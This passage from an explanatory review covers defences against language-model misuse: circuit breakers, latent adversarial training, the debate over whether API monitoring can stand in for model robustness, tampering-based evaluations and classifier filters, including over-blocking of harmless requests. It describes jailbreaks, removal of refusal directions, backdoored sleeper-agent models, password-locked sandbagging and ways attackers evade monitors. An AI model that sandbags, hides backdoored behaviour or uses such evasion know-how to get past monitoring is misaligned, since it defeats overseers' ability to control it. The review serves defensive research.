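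The two standards suit different threat models. Someone with a private copy of the weights can keep trying until something works, and may need only one reliable break. A company that sees every prompt can notice repeated attempts and close the account, so the number of attempts matters. Even the post's main defender in the comments called circuit breakers a major step forward and thought they generalised better than most defences. Another commenter noted that someone had jailbroken Cygnet within three hours.

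*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) strengthened an attack from the original evaluation, which alters the numbers representing the prompt inside the model. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral-7B and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3-8B. It requires access to the model's weights, and it worked equally well on three models without circuit breakers.

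Circuit breakers did better in a later re-test on a different task, where the aim was to recover an ability that a model shows only when given a password. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), circuit breakers kept every method tried, including fine-tuning, from recovering more than 19% of the hidden ability. On a circuit-broken model released by another team, the test score recovered, but the model's writing was much less coherent. O'Brien and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly removed circuit breakers, so how well circuit breakers resist fine-tuning seems to vary a lot with the set-up.

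### Latent adversarial training

Representation rerouting specifies what should happen to harmful activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead disturbs the model's internal ("latent") activations and trains the model to behave well anyway.

The idea reached the Alignment Forum in June 2022, when *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed it for a different problem. Jermyn was worried about models that behave well in training because they recognise that they are being trained, but behave badly once in use. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour, but some are practically impossible to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can produce that input, but it would trigger the bad behaviour by changing the model's activations, and an adversary with access to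 the activations might make that change directly.

Jermyn called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Each round has three steps:

1. The Agent processes an input and produces an output.
2. The Surgeon, which can see the input, the activations and the output, changes the activations so that the output becomes as bad as possible.
3. Training updates the Agent to do better despite the change.

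The Surgeon needs limits because it can force the model to write any word by changing the last layer enough. Jermyn suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. Jermyn also thought LAT had to start early, since a model that had already learned robust deception might have scrambled its internals too thoroughly for the Surgeon to find the switch. A commenter asked whether the training would encourage such scrambling. Casper thought it generally would not, because a model would have to know its own activations and be able to manipulate them.

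Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the idea on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They split the model into two parts: f, the layers up to the point of attack, and g, the layers after it. The objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the desired output and L the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The adversary picks the disturbance δᵢ that maximizes the loss within the size limit ε. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimize that worst-case loss. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula but adds the disturbance to the input, as f(xᵢ + δᵢ).

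Casper and colleagues used the disturbances as a stand-in for failures that nobody had foreseen, not to stop attackers who can edit activations. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, LAT usually balanced robustness and normal performance better than ordinary adversarial training did. The exception was removing backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training that set off unwanted behaviour) from a text generator, where LAT did better on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training did better on the other. With some settings, both methods made the backdoors stronger. A bad choice of layer could also make LAT worse than ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

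### Aiming at a particular harm

That version of LAT is untargeted: the adversary pushes the model away from the right answer, and any bad output will do. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer ỹᵢ:

min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

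The model is still trained to produce the good answer yᵢ. If yᵢ is a refusal and ỹᵢ is a set of harmful instructions, the adversary searches for an internal change that would make the model write the instructions, and training teaches the model to refuse despite that change. The team perturbed four layers at once, and only on the prompt tokens. The untargeted version did about as well on some jailbreaks but much worse on others.

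For jailbreaks, the team combined LAT with refusal training and a similar method that disturbs the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. The success rate of an attack combining many-shot jailbreaking with an automated search fell from 16.5% to zero. The model's MMLU score dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered nearly all harmless requests, although the team did not test it on OR-Bench. The team also found some prompts by hand that still worked.

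The comparison with R2D2 used the older Llama-2-7B. The LAT model did as well or better on all but one measure and needed far less computing power. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper said it needed 35 to 750 times less, depending on the measure. The paper reports about 36 times fewer GPU-hours and over 700 times fewer passes through the model. R2D2 needs more computing power because text comes in separate tokens, and finding a bad combination takes a long search. LAT's adversary changes activations, which are continuous numbers, so it can calculate which way to push them.

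The backdoor results were more striking. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* had found that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hides the bad behaviour without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another team had trained to give harmful help when a secret keyword appeared. They fine-tuned these models, without using the keyword, to prefer harmless answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword present, one model scored −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after fine-tuning with LAT. LAT also greatly improved the other four models' scores.

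Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that LAT solves the problem Anthropic had raised. Their experiment doesn't fully support that claim because it did not include Anthropic's models. LAT also needs examples of roughly the right kind of bad behaviour, though not the trigger.

LAT helped less with unlearning. The team added it to RMU on Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model repeatedly on two examples of hazardous text. The biology score rose to 50.3% with RMU alone and 43.0% with RMU and LAT, compared with 62.5% for the original model. Across the methods and subjects tested, this retraining closed about 75% of the gap to the original model when LAT wasn't used, and still closed about 60% when it was.

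The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both LAT papers in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the claims from their 2024 abstract. Casper and colleagues made the abstract of their untargeted study slightly more specific, changing the claim that LAT usually improves "robustness" to the claim that it usually improves "robustness to novel attacks".

In most chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal, so someone with the weights can remove that direction and get a model that rarely refuses. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a 2025 workshop paper, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues studied how LAT affects the way a model represents refusal, comparing it with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with adversarial training on the input embeddings. They found that LAT concentrates refusal in two directions, which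 account for about 75% of the variance they measured. This made the model more vulnerable to an attack that removes a direction computed from its own activations. In the LessWrong version of the study, however, LAT appears to spread refusal out more.

Even there, LAT did not make refusal impossible to remove. In the comments on the LessWrong post, the team reported that when it intervened at layer 4, where it had applied LAT, the model refused only about 7% of the time. Another 25% of its responses were invalid, and the rest were valid responses without a refusal.

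## Whether the model itself must be robust

Unlearning, circuit breakers and LAT all change the model itself. A company that offers its model only through an API has other options, because it sees every query and can close a customer's account. In the winter of 2023–24, people on the forums debated whether those options are enough.

In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued on LessWrong that research on adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. A robust model behaves well even on inputs designed to make it fail. O'Gara worried most about terrorists asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Models still lacked the knowledge to help much, but that might change within a few years, and they did not reliably refuse. One automated attack got harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude 2 only 2.1% of the time, but another succeeded 61% of the time.

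A decade of work on image classifiers gave little hope of a quick solution. On a simple test with ten categories of picture, the most robust classifiers still misclassified three in ten pictures when an attacker could make limited changes to the pictures. Using a second model to watch the first doesn't avoid the problem, because attackers can fool the second model too. Researchers had examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs and bypassed all of them. O'Gara still thought progress was possible, and that a defence would be worth having even if it stopped only unskilled attackers.

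### Greenblatt's answer

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments and expanded the reply into an Alignment Forum post in January 2024. Greenblatt agreed that robust models would make misuse easier to prevent, but thought a provider could manage with models no more robust than Claude 2 or GPT-4.

The plan for biology starts from a guess about how a chatbot would help terrorists. Greenblatt pictured a small group without top experts who keep getting stuck and need the equivalent of many hours of advice. That would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries, and each one is a chance to catch them. The provider would:

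1. Remove the most relevant biology from the training data and check that the resulting model is bad at it. Most customers would get this model.
2. Train a separate version on the removed material, for customers who need it and whose identity the provider has checked.
3. Have several models monitor the use of that version and pass the most suspicious queries to human reviewers.
4. Ban anyone caught misusing it, and involve the police if necessary.

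The bans keep attackers from practising. Ideally, attackers would learn that an attempt had failed only after losing their account. To test the system, the provider would ask experts in biology and language models to make about 50 varied bioweapon queries, and would expect to catch them almost every time.

Greenblatt used an example to show that the monitors could be quite bad. Suppose people can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a skilled attacker's query has a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 queries, then

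P(caught) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

So the provider catches nearly every attacker even though it misses 19 out of 20 dangerous queries. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Queries needed | Chance of catching each query (%) | Chance of catching the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 99.4 |
| 30 | 5 | 79 |
| 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 63 |

The formula also assumes that each query's chance of being caught is independent of the others. If 95% of attackers have found a way of writing that the monitors never flag, and the monitors flag everything from the other 5%, the average query still has a 5% chance of being caught, but the provider catches only 5% of the attackers. This is why Greenblatt wanted several monitors and wanted attackers to have no chance to practise against them. Attackers could still practise on a copy of the system built from open models, and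 Greenblatt would have let the expert testers do the same.

Greenblatt also warned that if more than 200 people try, one may get through by luck. With 200 independent attackers and a 99.4% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. To address this, Greenblatt proposed that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into people using the model to build bioweapons, the provider would have to shut down the biology version or make the monitoring much more reliable.

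O'Gara answered that the plan still relied on automated monitors, so better robustness would make the plan cheaper. If people read every query, monitoring a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who sends 300 queries a month would cost $18.75 at $15 an hour, almost the whole $20 subscription. Reading 0.1% of the queries would cost about two cents. O'Gara accepted that Claude 2 could probably meet the standard in Greenblatt's example, but expected attacks to improve, especially on models that accept images. Greenblatt thought some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's answers.

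### When a few queries are enough

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post supported the plan for the near term but doubted that it would work indefinitely. If a model knows more than human experts, a few answers might be dangerous, and governments with large budgets would have a reason to attack it. Greenblatt agreed, but thought this might happen only after AI had already transformed the world, except with specialised systems for designing drugs, viruses or proteins. Those systems have few enough uses that a person could perhaps check every request, though Greenblatt still found the prospect "pretty scary."

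Greenblatt treated cybercrime differently because thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are mainly makes hacking cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might only require limiting criminal queries to fewer than about 100,000. But a provider can't easily remove hacking skills from its main model, because customers use that model to write software.

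The plan doesn't cover open weights, since nobody monitors a private copy. Greenblatt argued that developers should not release the weights of models that make bioweapons much easier to build, at least until the world has strong defences against such weapons. When a commenter on LessWrong raised stolen weights, Greenblatt replied that the argument was only about APIs and that preventing theft was very useful. Fine-tuning through the provider is harder to handle, because a customer could teach the model things the monitors don't know. Greenblatt suggested allowing it only under large corporate contracts.

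Another commenter pointed out that companies have a commercial reason to monitor less, because a biology student who gets banned by mistake will move to a competitor with looser rules.

### Testing with stronger attacks

Greenblatt's calculation needs an estimate of how often attackers will succeed, including with prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Testers normally search for prompts that make a model misbehave, but they will always miss some, because there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the observable universe. In July 2024 Casper suggested on the Alignment Forum that testers approach this problem by also attacking the model's activations and fine-tuning its weights, even if customers will only be able to send prompts. This resembles the factor of safety that engineers use when they design buildings to carry several times the expected load. A model that still behaves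 well when attackers can change its activations and weights should also behave well when they can only send prompts.

Tampering is a realistic test for an open-weight model. For a model behind an API, the test assumes that resistance to tampering predicts resistance to unforeseen prompts, which Casper presented as a hypothesis. The hypothesis would gain support if the models that best resist tampering also best resisted new prompt attacks, though a model that resisted tampering but failed against a new prompt would count against it. If tampering breaks every model, as happened with Schwinn and Geisler's attack on circuit breakers, the test can't show which is safer.

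*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the premise on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. The tests used five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. The table gives WMDP biology scores for some of the methods, using the best version from each.

| Model | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | MT-Bench |
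|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tried an attack it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. This kind of tampering therefore usually gives an upper limit on what prompts can do, but five exceptions in 65 is a lot for a test meant to provide a safety margin.

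Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks. The correlation was weaker for the institute's secret attack. Adding tampering results to prompt results also modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack's results. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

The upper limit can be far above what prompts achieve. The best prompt attack raised the rerouted model's score by two points, while tampering raised it by forty. For every method that left the model usable, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning recovered over 30 points. The model trained with TAR held up much better but could barely hold a conversation. A company that insisted on resistance to tampering could not have released any of these models, even though some resisted prompts well. The comparison with buildings is also imperfect,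 because a heavier load strains a beam in much the same way as a lighter one, but fine-tuning may break a model by a different mechanism from a prompt. Che and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only models derived from Llama 3 8B.

### Filters in use

Anthropic came to rely heavily on filters outside the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. Another language model writes training examples of both kinds. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

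The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues assume, as Greenblatt does, that a non-expert would need many detailed answers, so a trick that works on one question is less of a concern. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, though some people extracted harmful information.

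The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. The human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results don't show how well the practical version would have done.

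A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that needed much less compute. Its first stage is a linear probe on the main model's activations, similar to the monitor that Zou and colleagues had tried. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate language model, which checks the question and answer together. The system then combines the results of the two stages. The probe and the language model shared fewer mistakes than two language models did, and Greenblatt's group of monitors would need this kind of reduced overlap.

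People attacked four versions using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
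| One filter reading question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got past the two filters in sequence and produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Outside experts later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

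Jailbreaks that get past filters can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack on the older filters and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with broader filters. If the filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations. It began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. This is close to Greenblatt's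 plan in that it restricts one version to vetted customers and monitors users over time.

The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but they caught most requests related to biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner. Fortune (2026) noted that users had complained about over-blocking before. Over 1,000 hours of attacks in a bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

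Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

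Anthropic wrote that making a model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak is more likely to unlock one of those than something dangerous. It and other companies also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. The scale is based on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding was minor by that standard, but it had still been enough for the government to act.

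The company also trains its models to refuse and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues generally for combining such measures, because controls on the training data, the model and the deployed system all have weaknesses when used alone.

Greenblatt's original assumptions may now be weakest in cybersecurity. They depended on models not being far better than human hackers, and by June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, announced that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had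 also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.
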